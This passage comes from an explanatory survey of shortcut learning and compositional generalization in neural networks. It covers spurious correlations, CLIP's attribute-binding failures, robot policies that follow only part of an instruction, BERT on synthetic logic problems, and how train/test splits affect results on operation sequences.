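Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, considered intended features that are noisy. An *overparameterized* model has more than enough capacity to fit every training example, so it can memorise those that its general rule gets wrong. Suppose a shortcut fails on 300 of 3,000 examples, while noise makes the intended feature misleading on 480. A model that uses the shortcut then has to memorise 300 examples instead of 480. The researchers proved that, under suitable conditions, the model that fits the data with the smallest weights relies on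 the shortcut for this reason.

One experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is common among women and rare among men. The networks had to identify hair colour, with a loss that gave equal weight to all four combinations of hair colour and gender. On the combination with the highest error rate, the narrowest network had a test error of 25.6 per cent. This error rose above 60 per cent in wide networks that fitted the training data perfectly, even though their average accuracy was better.

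Deleting examples until the four groups were the same size reversed the trend, and a wide network had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent. This supports the memorisation account, because a network that follows the intended feature has less to memorise when examples are deleted from the common groups, but not when those examples are reweighted.

Relying on a shortcut can also give the best results on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious correlation and test loss, so some reliance can improve the in-distribution result. Choosing between models by their in-distribution scores may therefore favour the one that relies more on the shortcut.

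The shortcut does more damage when the correlation is stronger. *Invisible Shortcuts* gave each ImageNet class its own image-compression setting and varied how often the class's images used that setting. Weak correlations did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the original test images, but strong ones reduced it significantly.

### When colour and shape are both part of the answer

All these accounts involve a single label, so a network that ignored the shortcut would do no worse out of distribution. With a composed input, the shortcut is often a concept that the network also has to recognise. Suppose the logistic regression has to predict both colour and shape, with a separate score for each. In training, red always appears with square and blue with circle, so both scores learn the same weights, 3c for colour and c for shape. For a red circle, both scores are 8c, and the model outputs "red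 square".

Removing colour from the input would make the shape prediction right but the colour prediction wrong. Both scores would then be −c, and the model would answer "blue circle". The shape score has to stop depending on colour while the colour score still depends on it, so methods that make the whole network insensitive to a shortcut won't work.

Co-occurrence can also slow learning when the cues are equal in size. Suppose both cues have size 1, and red squares and blue circles make up 95 per cent of the training images, so the correlation between colour and shape is ρ = 0.9. If a linear model learns to output the shape cue by gradient descent on squared error, its error shrinks as e^(−(1+ρ)t) on the common combinations and as e^(−(1−ρ)t) on the rare ones. The table shows how far the output has moved from zero to the correct value.

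| training time t | red squares and blue circles | red circles and blue squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 18% |
| 10 | over 99% | 63% |
| 30 | over 99% | 95% |

The model learns what colour and shape have in common 19 times as fast as it learns to tell them apart. The same happens if it must output colour. If the rare combinations never occur, ρ is 1 and the right-hand column stays at zero.

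*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to facts that a network has to combine. It breaks the training data into components whose strengths determine what the network learns and when. The network can make an inference that combines two relations only after it has learned both. On this account, the same learning process can produce lasting failure, gradual improvement or sudden success, depending on how the relations appear in the training data.

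Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied how models generalise to new combinations even when the parts arrive already separated. They analysed *kernel models*, which keep their internal features fixed and train only the final layer. Very wide networks behave approximately like this. For an input with two parts, a and b, the output on a training combination has the form

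f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

For a combination of parts a and b seen in training, the model adds a value for a, a value for b, and a term specific to that combination. The last term lets the model fit any training data. A new combination has no such term, so the model can only add the values for a and b. This works for adding digits, but it rules out learning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

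Even when the task has the right form, the training pairs may not determine the right values. Suppose a linear model is trained on the earlier pairs (0,1), (1,0), (2,3) and (3,2), receives the identity of each digit, and learns only how much to add for it. Gradient descent from zero on squared error gives 0 and 1 a value of ½ each, and 2 and 3 a value of 2½ each. These values produce the correct sum for all four training pairs without distinguishing 0 from 1, but for only 4 of the 12 new pairs.

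Training on one full row and one full column of the table, seven pairs in all, would determine every sum for this model. For example, the sum for (2,3) equals the sum for (2,0) plus the sum for (0,3) minus the sum for (0,0). Without this additive structure, training would have to cover all 16 pairs.

Kernel models with an extra term for each combination can still fail on addition, because they store part of the answer in the terms for the training combinations, and that part is missing for a new combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. They also describe a shortcut bias caused by uneven training data. Their theory matched the behaviour of convolutional networks and vision transformers on tasks with similar structure, but it may not hold for networks that change their internal features during training.

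### When a network learns the parts anyway

Networks sometimes learn a shortcut first but later come to rely more on the intended feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed this in a network trained on coloured MNIST digits. It learned colour quickly, but the digit later became the dominant feature. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, while training on smaller batches weakened it. In their theory, computing each step from the whole dataset mainly trains the part of the network that detects the shortcut, whereas the randomness of small batches favours the part that detects the intended feature.

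The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, but for composed inputs, much of what needs explaining is whether such parts form. Small batches aren't a general solution, since Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search and still found networks that ignored the more reliable cues.

A network may also learn to distinguish the parts before it can handle new combinations. Uselis and colleagues found that their models could distinguish individual concepts when the diversity of the training combinations was only around 25 per cent. A *linearly factored representation*, in which the vector for "red square" is the sum of one vector for "red" and one for "square", appeared only with much more diversity, and accuracy on unseen combinations rose along with it. A network with low accuracy on new combinations may therefore still have learned the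 concepts, and retraining only its last layer can sometimes help it use them better.

Simplicity bias may help a network learn the parts. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that gradient descent tends to learn simpler mappings faster, which can favour compositional ones. With ten colours and ten shapes, a compositional rule needs 20 entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a list of every combination needs 100. But if training includes only ten combinations, with no colour or shape repeated, a list of those ten is shorter than the rule.

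## What do experiments with images, video and robots show?

Ahn and colleagues tested both extremes on videos of hands moving everyday objects. In one training set each verb appeared with only one object, and in the other every verb appeared with every object.

### Objects are easier than verbs

The balanced set had ten verbs, such as "moving something up" and "pushing something from left to right", and ten objects, such as a ball, a book and a spoon. Its 2,555 training videos included all 100 pairs. A vision transformer with no pretraining learned the objects much faster than the verbs, and its final accuracy was higher on objects. The choice of verbs may explain some of the difference, since "moving something away from something" is close to "moving two things away from each other", while a bottle doesn't look much like a coin. Another reason may be that objects are more available to the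 network, because a single frame can show them.

The biased set had four verbs (moving up, moving down, pushing left and pushing right) and four objects (a book, a remote control, a glass and a bottle). Training included only four pairs, with 40 videos of each, so each object appeared with only one verb. The researchers trained CLIP on these videos and tested it on the other 12 pairs. It named the objects well, but its accuracy on verbs was below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

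A score below chance is more informative here than a score at chance, because it suggests that the network infers the verb from the object. Such a network gets every new pair wrong, for the same reason that the first-image rule failed on all 12 new pairs of digits. A network that had learned nothing about the verbs would still guess a quarter of them correctly.

CLIP relied on the object to predict both the object and the motion, although relying on the motion for both would have fitted the training labels just as well. A vision transformer without pretraining did the same, so pretraining can't be the only cause.

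### Counting the wrong answers

Larger collections have gaps in less regular places. Sth-com, a dataset of 79,000 videos, has 161 verbs and 248 objects, but only 12.8 per cent of the possible pairs occur in it. To find out whether networks fall back on familiar pairs, Ahn's team looked at videos of pairs absent from training and kept only those that the network got wrong. *False Seen Prediction* (FSP) is the share of these errors that name a pair from the training set:

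FSP = (wrong answers that name a trained pair) / (all wrong answers)

*False Co-occurrence Prediction* (FCP) is stricter and counts only frequent pairs:

FCP = (wrong answers that name a frequent trained pair) / (all wrong answers)

A pair is frequent if it has more than μ + σ training videos, where μ is the mean number per trained pair and σ is the standard deviation.

The researchers applied both measures to C2C, an earlier method that accounts for how well each verb and object fit together. With CLIP as the underlying network, C2C's FSP rose from 53 to 63 per cent during training and its FCP from 26 to 29 per cent. If errors fell evenly on all possible pairs, FSP would be no more than about 13 per cent. That baseline is too low for a fair comparison, because a sensible mistake is usually a plausible pair, and plausible pairs are more likely to be in the training set. The increase during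 training is better evidence of shortcut learning, although one kind of error can also become a larger share of the total because other kinds become rarer. The gap in accuracy between trained and new pairs also widened during training.

In a large fraction of these errors, C2C named the right object and the wrong verb. It mislabelled 69 per cent of the videos of somebody closing a drawer, most often as "opening". It made 140 errors on videos of somebody unfolding paper, and in 80 of them it answered "folding paper". Not every error was a shortcut, and the researchers left out one large group of apparent mistakes, in which the model answered "pencil" where the label was "paper", because nearly all of those videos showed somebody covering a pencil with paper.

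A third measure, the *compositional gap*, compares accuracy on whole pairs with accuracy on the parts:

gap = accuracy on pairs − (accuracy on verbs × accuracy on objects)

If errors on verbs and objects were independent, the accuracy on pairs would equal the product of the verb and object accuracies. On new pairs, C2C with CLIP identified 54.4 per cent of verbs and 56.1 per cent of objects correctly, which gives a product of 30.5 per cent. It got 30.1 per cent of the pairs right, 0.4 points below the product, so correct verbs and correct objects coincided slightly less often than they would by chance. On trained pairs, its accuracy was 3.2 points above the product.

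This is weak evidence on its own, because the difference is small and changed to +1.7 when the researchers added a constant to the score of every new pair. They present the gap as a diagnostic to read alongside the other measures.

### Supplying the missing pairs

The remedy, RCORE, creates artificial examples of missing pairs. It blends a still frame from one video into the moving region of another, so a video of somebody opening a drawer might also contain a faint box. If the blend gives the box a weight of 0.3, the label becomes 70 per cent "opening drawer" and 30 per cent "opening box".

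RCORE also penalises the network when a frequent pair scores too close to the new one:

penalty = Σ max(0, s(frequent pair) − s(new pair) + m)

Here s is the network's score for a pair, and m is a margin set to 0.5. The sum covers frequent training pairs that share one part with the video. Also penalising rarer pairs made the results worse.

Another part of RCORE makes the network sensitive to frame order. C2C's internal representation of the verb hardly changed when a video ran backwards. The cosine similarity between the forward and reversed representations was 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. RCORE penalises this similarity, and training brought it down to −0.79. It also encourages low-confidence verb predictions when the frames are in random order. The reversal penalty suits opening and closing better than shaking, which looks much the same in reverse.

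The table gives percentage accuracy on whole pairs. EK100-com is a set of kitchen videos that covers only 7.5 per cent of possible pairs. InternVideo2 is a network pretrained on video.

| dataset and network | C2C, trained pairs | RCORE, trained pairs | C2C, new pairs | RCORE, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sth-com, CLIP | 46.3 | 45.0 | 30.1 | 33.9 |
| Sth-com, InternVideo2 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
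| EK100-com, CLIP | 42.7 | 39.7 | 21.6 | 28.4 |
| EK100-com, InternVideo2 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 30.3 | 37.3 |

RCORE scored 3.8 to 7.0 points higher on new pairs and 1.3 to 6.3 points lower on trained ones. In separate tests on Sth-com's validation set, the frame-order component alone added 3.8 points on new pairs, the artificial pairs and their penalty added 3.1, and all the components together added 5.0. The artificial pairs and their penalty also lowered the score on trained pairs by 4.2 points.

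A simpler change to C2C achieves some of this improvement. When the researchers added a constant, chosen on the validation set, to C2C's scores for all new pairs, its accuracy on new pairs with CLIP rose to 34.0 per cent, level with RCORE. C2C had therefore been scoring new pairs too low as a group. RCORE still recognised verbs in new pairs better, naming 59.0 per cent of them against the adjusted C2C's 56.6, and it lost less accuracy on trained pairs, where the adjusted C2C fell to 42.1 per cent.

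Pretraining on video helped C2C more than RCORE did, but it did not remove all bias. On Sth-com, C2C with InternVideo2 was still 12 points less accurate on new pairs than on trained ones, its compositional gap was −0.6, and its FSP remained high. RCORE halved the accuracy difference. A version of InternVideo2 with a vision network about 11 times as large still had a 10-point difference after the same treatment. At the end of training, RCORE with CLIP still predicted a trained pair in 44 per cent of its errors on new pairs.

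### Earlier experiments with photographs

An earlier study of photographs had found a difference similar to the one between objects and verbs. Misra, Gupta and Hebert (2017), in *From Red Wine to Red Tomato*, used MIT-States, a collection of about 53,000 images, each labelled with one of 115 attributes and one of 245 objects. They trained on 1,292 pairs, such as "large elephant", and tested on 700 other pairs made from the same attributes and objects.

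The simplest method trains one classifier for each attribute and one for each object, then multiplies their probabilities. This treats "small" as the same property everywhere, but a small elephant is much larger than a small snake. Misra's team therefore trained a network that takes the weights of the "small" and "elephant" classifiers and produces the weights of a "small elephant" classifier. Similar objects have similar classifiers, so what the network learns about one pair can carry over to related pairs.

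Their method chose the correct pair 13.1 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for multiplying the attribute and object classifiers' scores and 0.14 per cent for guessing. The researchers also measured average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks images of the right pair above other images. Their method scored 10.4, the object classifier alone 9.2, the product of the two classifiers 8.8 and the attribute classifier alone 2.2. Multiplying by the attribute score was therefore slightly worse than using the object classifier alone.

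A second dataset, with triples such as "man sitting on chair", gave a similar result. Classifiers for the two nouns scored 4.9 with or without the relation between them, while the relation alone scored 0.4.

These results make it harder to define a shortcut, because some dependence between the parts belongs to the intended rule. A network has to know what an object is to judge whether it is small, so removing all influence of the object on the attribute would make the network worse.

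The system in this test could choose only among the 700 new pairs, so it could not answer with one it had seen in training. Much of the later research on video similarly limited the choice to pairs known to occur in the dataset. Ahn and colleagues argue that this hides the tendency to predict trained pairs, and for their own main results they let systems choose any possible pair.

An object's viewpoint can play the same role as an attribute. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) trained convolutional networks to identify both an object's category and its viewpoint. The researchers varied the number of combinations in the training set, up to a limit, and always tested on the same held-out set. One biased training set contained half of the possible combinations.

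Researchers compared a network that computes two answers from shared layers with a pair of separate networks, one for each answer. Sharing layers helped on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did significantly better on new ones. Testing only on familiar combinations would therefore have favoured the design that handles new ones worse.

Separate networks still receive the whole image, so the one that predicts the category could use the viewpoint as a shortcut. Their advantage over a shared network may be that each predicts only one property and can discard the other, while a shared network has to keep both. Separating the outputs is a weaker safeguard against shortcuts than separating the inputs, as a part-wise network does.

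### Which colour belongs to which object?

When a picture contains two objects, a model can recognise every part and still mix up which goes with which. For example, a red cube beside a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a blue cube beside a red sphere. Matching each property to its object is called *attribute binding*.

CLIP turns an image into one vector and a caption into another, then compares them. Suppose that the vector for a caption were simply the sum of the vectors for its words. The two captions would then be identical:

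red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) described models like CLIP as *bags of words*, representations that record which words are present but ignore their order. A linearly factored representation has the same weakness when there are two objects, because the sum of all their parts doesn't show which parts belong to which object.

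CLIP's training puts little pressure on it to keep that connection. It learns to pick out an image's caption from the captions of other images, which usually mention different things and rarely contain the same words in another order. A model can therefore do well by matching the words to the contents of the picture, a shortcut that fails only when somebody swaps the words.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the failure in the comparison between an image and a caption. On this account, CLIP's image vectors distinguish the two arrangements of cube and sphere, and so do its caption vectors, but the comparison between them doesn't use that information. That would make binding easier to repair than if the information were missing.

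Researchers usually test binding by giving a model an image with a correct caption and a *hard negative*, a wrong caption that differs from the correct one as little as possible. But a small change can turn a sensible sentence into an odd one. A model can then choose "a horse eating grass" over "grass eating a horse" without using the image.

*SugarCrepe* (2023) demonstrated the problem using two models that never saw the images. One, Vera, scored how much sense each caption made, and the other scored its grammar. Each model chose the caption with the higher score. These "blind" models did better than the best of 17 versions of CLIP on nearly all the existing benchmarks. The result is similar to that of the text classifiers that labelled pairs of sentences without reading the premise.

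SugarCrepe was meant to be a better benchmark, but *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) again found that blind models, which don't see the image, perform strongly on tests of this kind because the text of correct and incorrect captions differs systematically.

The criticism affects high scores more than low ones, because a model that scores well may have only learned to avoid odd sentences, which extra training on hard negatives could teach it to do. Low scores on an easy test are still failures. Not all models that process images and text necessarily share CLIP's weakness. In the experiment by Minegishi and colleagues, the leading models of 2026 that always picked out patterns such as small-large-small had to connect each size with the right position, though only in simple pictures.

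### How a robot can ignore its instructions

In robot control, the scene can make part of the instruction unnecessary. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) trained robots to pick up one of four coloured cubes and put it on one of four plates in the same colours. People demonstrated only same-colour combinations, such as the blue cube on the blue plate. All the cubes and plates were always on the table, so the opening scene did not reveal the task. But once the gripper held the blue cube, the camera image was enough to predict the blue plate, and a network could ignore the rest of the instruction. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, a real robot picked up the right cube but put it on the blue plate.

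They found similar behaviour in robot models that other developers had trained on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated household tasks. Six of the tasks involve moving an object to a target, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers made five new tasks from the same objects and targets, such as putting the bottle on the stove, and ran each one 150 times. The last two columns of the table show how often the robot, when given a new task, instead completed a familiar one that shared its object or target. All figures are percentages.

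| model | success on familiar tasks | success on new tasks | did familiar task with same object | did familiar task with same target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 48.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.4 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 2.8 |
| π0-FAST | 88.8 | 19.5 | 41.9 | 4.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 25.5 |

The last two columns serve the same purpose as Gerigk and colleagues' shortcut rate. When these robots completed a wrong task, it almost always matched half of the instruction. The robots completed no task in 8 to 38 per cent of trials, and those failures could have other causes. In two trials with a blank instruction, π0.5 turned on the stove in one and put a bowl on a plate in the other.

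In the simulated cube experiment, each cube started in the same quarter of the table as the plate of its own colour, so no demonstration showed the arm carrying a cube to another quarter. A robot could therefore fail because it had not learned the movement, even if it understood the instruction. To check whether the robot was responding to the instruction, the researchers kept the image fixed and changed only the colour named. After ordinary training, the movements π0.5 planned for different colours largely overlapped, as one would expect if it was ignoring the words.

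### Training on instructions that nobody demonstrated

CRAFT, the remedy from Yang and colleagues, pairs existing images with altered instructions. For instance, it might take a frame in which the robot is about to put the yellow cube on the yellow plate and change the instruction to "green plate". No demonstration shows the right movement from that position. Other demonstrations show the robot putting the green cube on the green plate, but copying their movements wouldn't work because the arm starts from a different position.

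CRAFT avoids this by having the network compute two separate representations. The *skill representation* comes from the image and the instruction, and should record what the robot has to do now, such as "place on the green plate". The *state representation* comes from the image alone. The network predicts the movement from both.

During training, CRAFT pairs the skill representation from the altered yellow-cube example with the state representation from a real green-plate demonstration, and trains the network to predict the movement in that demonstration. The network can do this only if the skill representation records "green plate", even though the image in the altered example shows a yellow cube, which had always gone to the yellow plate. The network therefore learns to follow the instruction without anyone having to demonstrate the new combination.

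Other altered instructions change only a later step. If the robot is still reaching for the yellow cube, changing the plate should not affect its movement yet. CRAFT needs both kinds of example. On new combinations, π0.5 succeeded 14.7 per cent of the time when training altered the current step, 0.4 per cent when it altered only later steps, and 84.2 per cent when it included both kinds of example.

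The table shows success rates, in per cent, on new combinations in simulation. The harder task adds pressing a coloured button at the end, and its demonstrations covered only the all-red and all-blue combinations.

| task and training | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick and place, ordinary | 8.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| pick and place, CRAFT | 84.2 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| pick, place and press, ordinary | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
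| pick, place and press, CRAFT | 62.6 | 40.7 | 31.9 |

Success on demonstrated combinations stayed at 94 per cent or higher with CRAFT. On the real robot, success on new combinations rose from 9 of 60 trials to 43 of 60. Both methods succeeded in 19 of 20 real-robot trials on demonstrated combinations.

Ordinary training can work better for some models than the table suggests. Training only a small set of weights added to the part of π0.5 that processes images and text raised its success rate on pick and place to 46.3 per cent. A method that amplifies the effect of the instruction while the robot is running raised it further, to 66.5 per cent. With either method, π0 and GR00T stayed below 7 per cent.

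In simulation, the researchers chose which saved version of each model to report by its score on the same trials that they then reported. This makes all the scores somewhat too high, but since they did it for every method, it is unlikely to explain differences this large. More importantly, the test combinations were not entirely new to CRAFT, because its altered instructions named them, although never with a demonstrated movement. RCORE's artificial videos can likewise include pairs that later appear in its test. Both methods fill in missing combinations of parts, using parts that the researchers know in advance. CRAFT also assumes a fixed order of steps, so it doesn't address instructions that rearrange them.

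### Which words does a robot follow?

When two parts of an instruction always occur together in training, a robot may come to depend on one more than the other. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, measured this for colour, object, size, position and verb. For each pair of factors, they trained a robot model on 300 simulated demonstrations in which each value of one factor always appeared with the same value of the other. For example, if all blue things were stars and all red things were cups, they might then ask the robot for a blue cup in a scene with only a blue star and a red cup.

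The robot can't succeed, but its choice reveals which word it follows. If N₁ is the number of trials in which it follows factor 1 and N₂ the number in which it follows factor 2, the *Factor Dominance Rate* is

FDR = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

In the comparison of colour with object, π0.5 had a rate of 57 per cent, so it followed colour in about 79 per cent of the trials in which it followed one or the other. The other five models tested also followed colour more often than object, with rates from 18 to 42 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the videos of these trials and agreed with human judges on 88.7 per cent of a sample of 80.

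Across all the pairs, the researchers found a broadly consistent order of colour, object, position, verb and size, though one of the six models, OpenVLA-oft, departed from it. The order is not clear-cut, because it counts any lead of more than 5 points as a win. Colour beat object by wide margins, but in five of the models it led verb by only 1 to 7 points. The tests involving verbs also used a different kind of scene, in which the robot could carry out the instruction correctly.

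Qi's team then used this order to decide which combinations people should demonstrate. On a grid of two factors, their strategy, V, fills a column by fixing the weaker factor at one value and varying the stronger one. It then adds the diagonal and the cells next to it, so that most values appear with more than one partner. They compared V with a random selection and with an L-shaped set of one full row and one full column.

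In simulation, V matched or beat both alternatives in most settings. It led by 10 points when the factors were colour and object. When all five factors varied, it did better with 400 demonstrations than the others did with 800. The main exception was verb and size with π0.5, where V succeeded 51 per cent of the time and random selection 68 per cent. The researchers suggest that size is hard to learn from images however the demonstrations are chosen.

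They also tested GR00T N1.7 on a real robot arm, with 16 instructions for each task and three trials of each instruction.

| task and factors | demonstrations | L-shaped | random | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving buns (colour, position) | 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| moving buns (colour, position) | 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| adding sauce to pizza (position, object) | 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
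| handling cups (verb, colour) | 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

These scores include instructions from the training set as well as new ones, so they don't measure compositional generalization alone. The comparison also held constant the total number of changes between set-ups. A random jump often changes two factors at once, while V mostly changes one, so V may have covered more of the 16 instructions with the same number of changes.

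But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because with only 100 demonstrations, V also beat a training set that covered all 16 bun instructions. The researchers attribute this to V having more demonstrations of each instruction. The L-shaped set also did poorly, even though one full row and one full column were enough for the additive model described earlier to determine every sum. In such a set, every value outside the shared row and column appears with only one partner, so training does little to make a network treat the parts as separate if it doesn't already.

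## What happens with logic problems, formulas and programs?

RCORE and CRAFT fill gaps in the training data, but they would not have helped BERT with the logic problems that Zhang and colleagues gave it, because its training data had no such gaps. The researchers chose these problems, called SimpleLogic, to rule out the usual reasons for failure. All the sentences follow one template, the problems require no outside knowledge, and BERT is large enough to solve every one.

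### Random problems, made in two ways

Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. It has facts such as "Alice is kind", rules with one to three conditions, and a single adjective as the query. A problem can have up to four times as many rules as adjectives.

Suppose Alice is kind and tired. The rules are that anyone kind and tired is quiet, anyone quiet is patient, and anyone brave is loud. *Forward chaining* answers a query by adding every fact the rules allow, round by round. The first round adds "quiet" and the second adds "patient", so "patient" is provable at depth 2. "Loud" is unprovable because no fact or rule makes Alice brave.

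Zhang's team proved that BERT can carry out this procedure. In their construction, the first layer puts the text into a usable format and the later layers perform the rounds of forward chaining. A BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 rounds. The team set the weights of the standard version by hand to follow this construction, and it solved every problem up to depth 10.

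They then checked whether training would find weights that work as well. A uniform sample of all possible problems would have been little use for training, because over 99.99 per cent of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so the researchers used two other methods. *Rule-Priority* (RP) picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules evenly from their ranges, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then works out the answer. *Label-Priority* (LP) first decides at random which adjectives are true, then writes facts and rules consistent with those choices.

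Each dataset had 560,000 problems, 80,000 for each depth from 0 to 6. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent at each depth.

| depth | trained on RP, tested on RP | trained on RP, tested on LP | trained on LP, tested on RP | trained on LP, tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 66.9 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 53.0 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 54.2 | 99.9 |
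| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 59.5 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 99.7 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 69.2 | 99.0 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Long proofs can't fully explain the low scores, because both networks scored above 95 per cent at depth 6 on problems generated the same way as their training problems. The network trained on LP did worst on RP problems at depth 2 and improved as the proofs grew longer, which is hard to explain if it reasons correctly and only loses track in long proofs.

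A network trained on a mixture of RP and LP had near-perfect accuracy on new problems from the same mixture. The researchers then changed LP slightly so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs. On these problems, the network's accuracy fell to 80.3 per cent at depth 3 and 55.2 per cent at depth 6.

### Why more rules mean more proofs

Adding a rule never undoes a proof, so if the adjectives and facts stay the same, extra rules can only raise the chance that a random query is provable. In the RP data, 49.9 per cent of queries were provable in problems with 38 rules, and 92.7 per cent in problems with 80 rules.

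The strength of this relationship depends on how people generate the problems. It followed a different curve in RP, in LP and in uniformly drawn problems. A network that has learned the curve for one kind of problem will make errors on the others.

The number of facts works in the same way. A less obvious statistic is what Zhang's team call the *branching factor*:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

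The branching factor is the average number of adjectives in a statement, with a fact counting as one. A rule with three conditions is harder to trigger than a rule with one, so a higher branching factor makes a proof less likely.

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, the researchers built a balanced version of RP in which half of the queries were provable at each number of rules up to 80. The dataset's size and the spread of rule counts stayed the same. The table shows accuracy at depth 6.

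| trained on | tested on RP | tested on balanced RP | tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| balanced RP | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The network trained on ordinary RP lost 7.2 points on the balanced problems. Zhang's team argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this loss. This claim is a little too strong, because the network trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points, so the balanced problems may be slightly harder in themselves. The improvement on LP from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent is better evidence that the statistic was hindering learning. The statistic was only a small part of the problem, though, since the second network still scored 29 points lower on LP than on RP.

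### Is it feasible to remove the statistics?

Balancing works by throwing examples away. Suppose that a fraction p of the problems with some feature are provable, where p is more than half. The balanced set can keep all the unprovable ones and an equal number of provable ones, which is 2(1 − p) of the total. To end up with as many examples as before, the researchers have to generate at least

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

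times as many. For problems with 80 rules, that is about 7 times. They generated 10 times as many problems, 5.6 million in all, which took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. Extending the balance to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times as many.

The cost grows when several features have to be balanced together, because together they predict the answer better.

| features held fixed | provable | problems to generate |
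|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These multiples are lower bounds, since each row covers only one set of values and other sets may be more lopsided. Zhang's team concludes that removing many statistical features at once is computationally infeasible.

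Their figures show this for resampling, but other methods don't have the same drawback. For example, somebody could replace the rule "anyone quiet is patient" in Alice's problem with "anyone brave is patient". The new problem has the same number of facts and rules and the same branching factor, but "patient" is no longer provable. A dataset made of such pairs would balance all three features at once, but would need one extra problem for each original. Roy, Elamparithy M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, made some of their unprovable problems similarly, by altering a condition in a rule.

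Edited pairs can introduce new cues. The altered problem contains a condition, "brave", that nothing in the problem establishes, and a network could learn to look for such conditions. But that cue is more closely related to the logic than the number of rules is.

Another way to avoid the shortcut is to change what the network predicts. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) adds proof steps to the SimpleLogic problems, so that a network can learn which rule to apply next instead of answering true or false in one step. The number of rules is little help in predicting which rule comes next.

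The researchers' other argument, that statistical features are countless, is harder to answer. Any method that needs a list of the features will miss those that nobody has thought of. Removing them all is also impossible, because each problem has only one right answer, so a set of features detailed enough to identify the problem predicts the label perfectly. A realistic aim is to remove the statistics that are easier to learn than the reasoning.

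### When is a sequence of operations new?

Research on sequences of operations has a longer history of mixed results. In the SCAN tests, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a network turns commands such as "walk twice" into a series of actions. Networks that had seen "jump" only on its own mostly failed on "jump twice", although they could carry out "walk twice". *Faith and Fate* (Nouha Dziri and colleagues, 2023) argues that transformers often solve multi-step problems, such as long multiplication, by matching pieces of calculations from their training data instead of learning the procedure.

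Other studies found that similar networks generalised almost perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to the way researchers divide sequences between training and testing. Their name for the overlap described earlier, in which different sequences amount to the same function, is *composition equivalence*. They measure it by running two sequences, F and G, on N random inputs:

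score(F, G) = (number of inputs on which F and G give the same output) / N

They used 1,000 inputs and linked any two sequences that agreed on at least 1 per cent of them. Sequences that are connected by a chain of links form a class. The degree of sharing between training and test is then

δ = (test sequences whose class also appears in training) / (all test sequences)

Their cleanest experiment used six functions that each replace every letter with another according to a random table. No two sequences of these functions gave the same results, so δ was zero. The researchers trained small transformers on 80 per cent of the sequences, showing only the input and the final output. The transformers did well on new strings when they had trained on the sequence, but scored zero on the held-out sequences, even when the sequences had only two functions.

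The researchers then added a function that does nothing, and accuracy on new sequences became nearly perfect. "Scramble, do nothing, swap" gives the same result as "do nothing, scramble, swap", so a network trained on one can answer the other without having learned what "scramble" does. In a related test with six real functions and one that does nothing, each class had seven sequences, one for each possible position of the do-nothing function. The network needed four or five of the seven in training to get the rest right.

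The other experiment used six string operations, including those described earlier. The researchers varied how much the training and test sequences had in common but kept the test set the same size.

| test sequences with an equivalent in training | accuracy on test sequences |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The results depend heavily on the threshold for calling two sequences equivalent. In a separate set of runs with the 1 per cent threshold, accuracy was 4 per cent with no sharing and 70 per cent with full sharing. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent changed these figures to 84 and 91 per cent. At the higher threshold, sequences that agreed on 90 per cent of inputs counted as different, so a test set with supposedly no sharing was full of near-duplicates.

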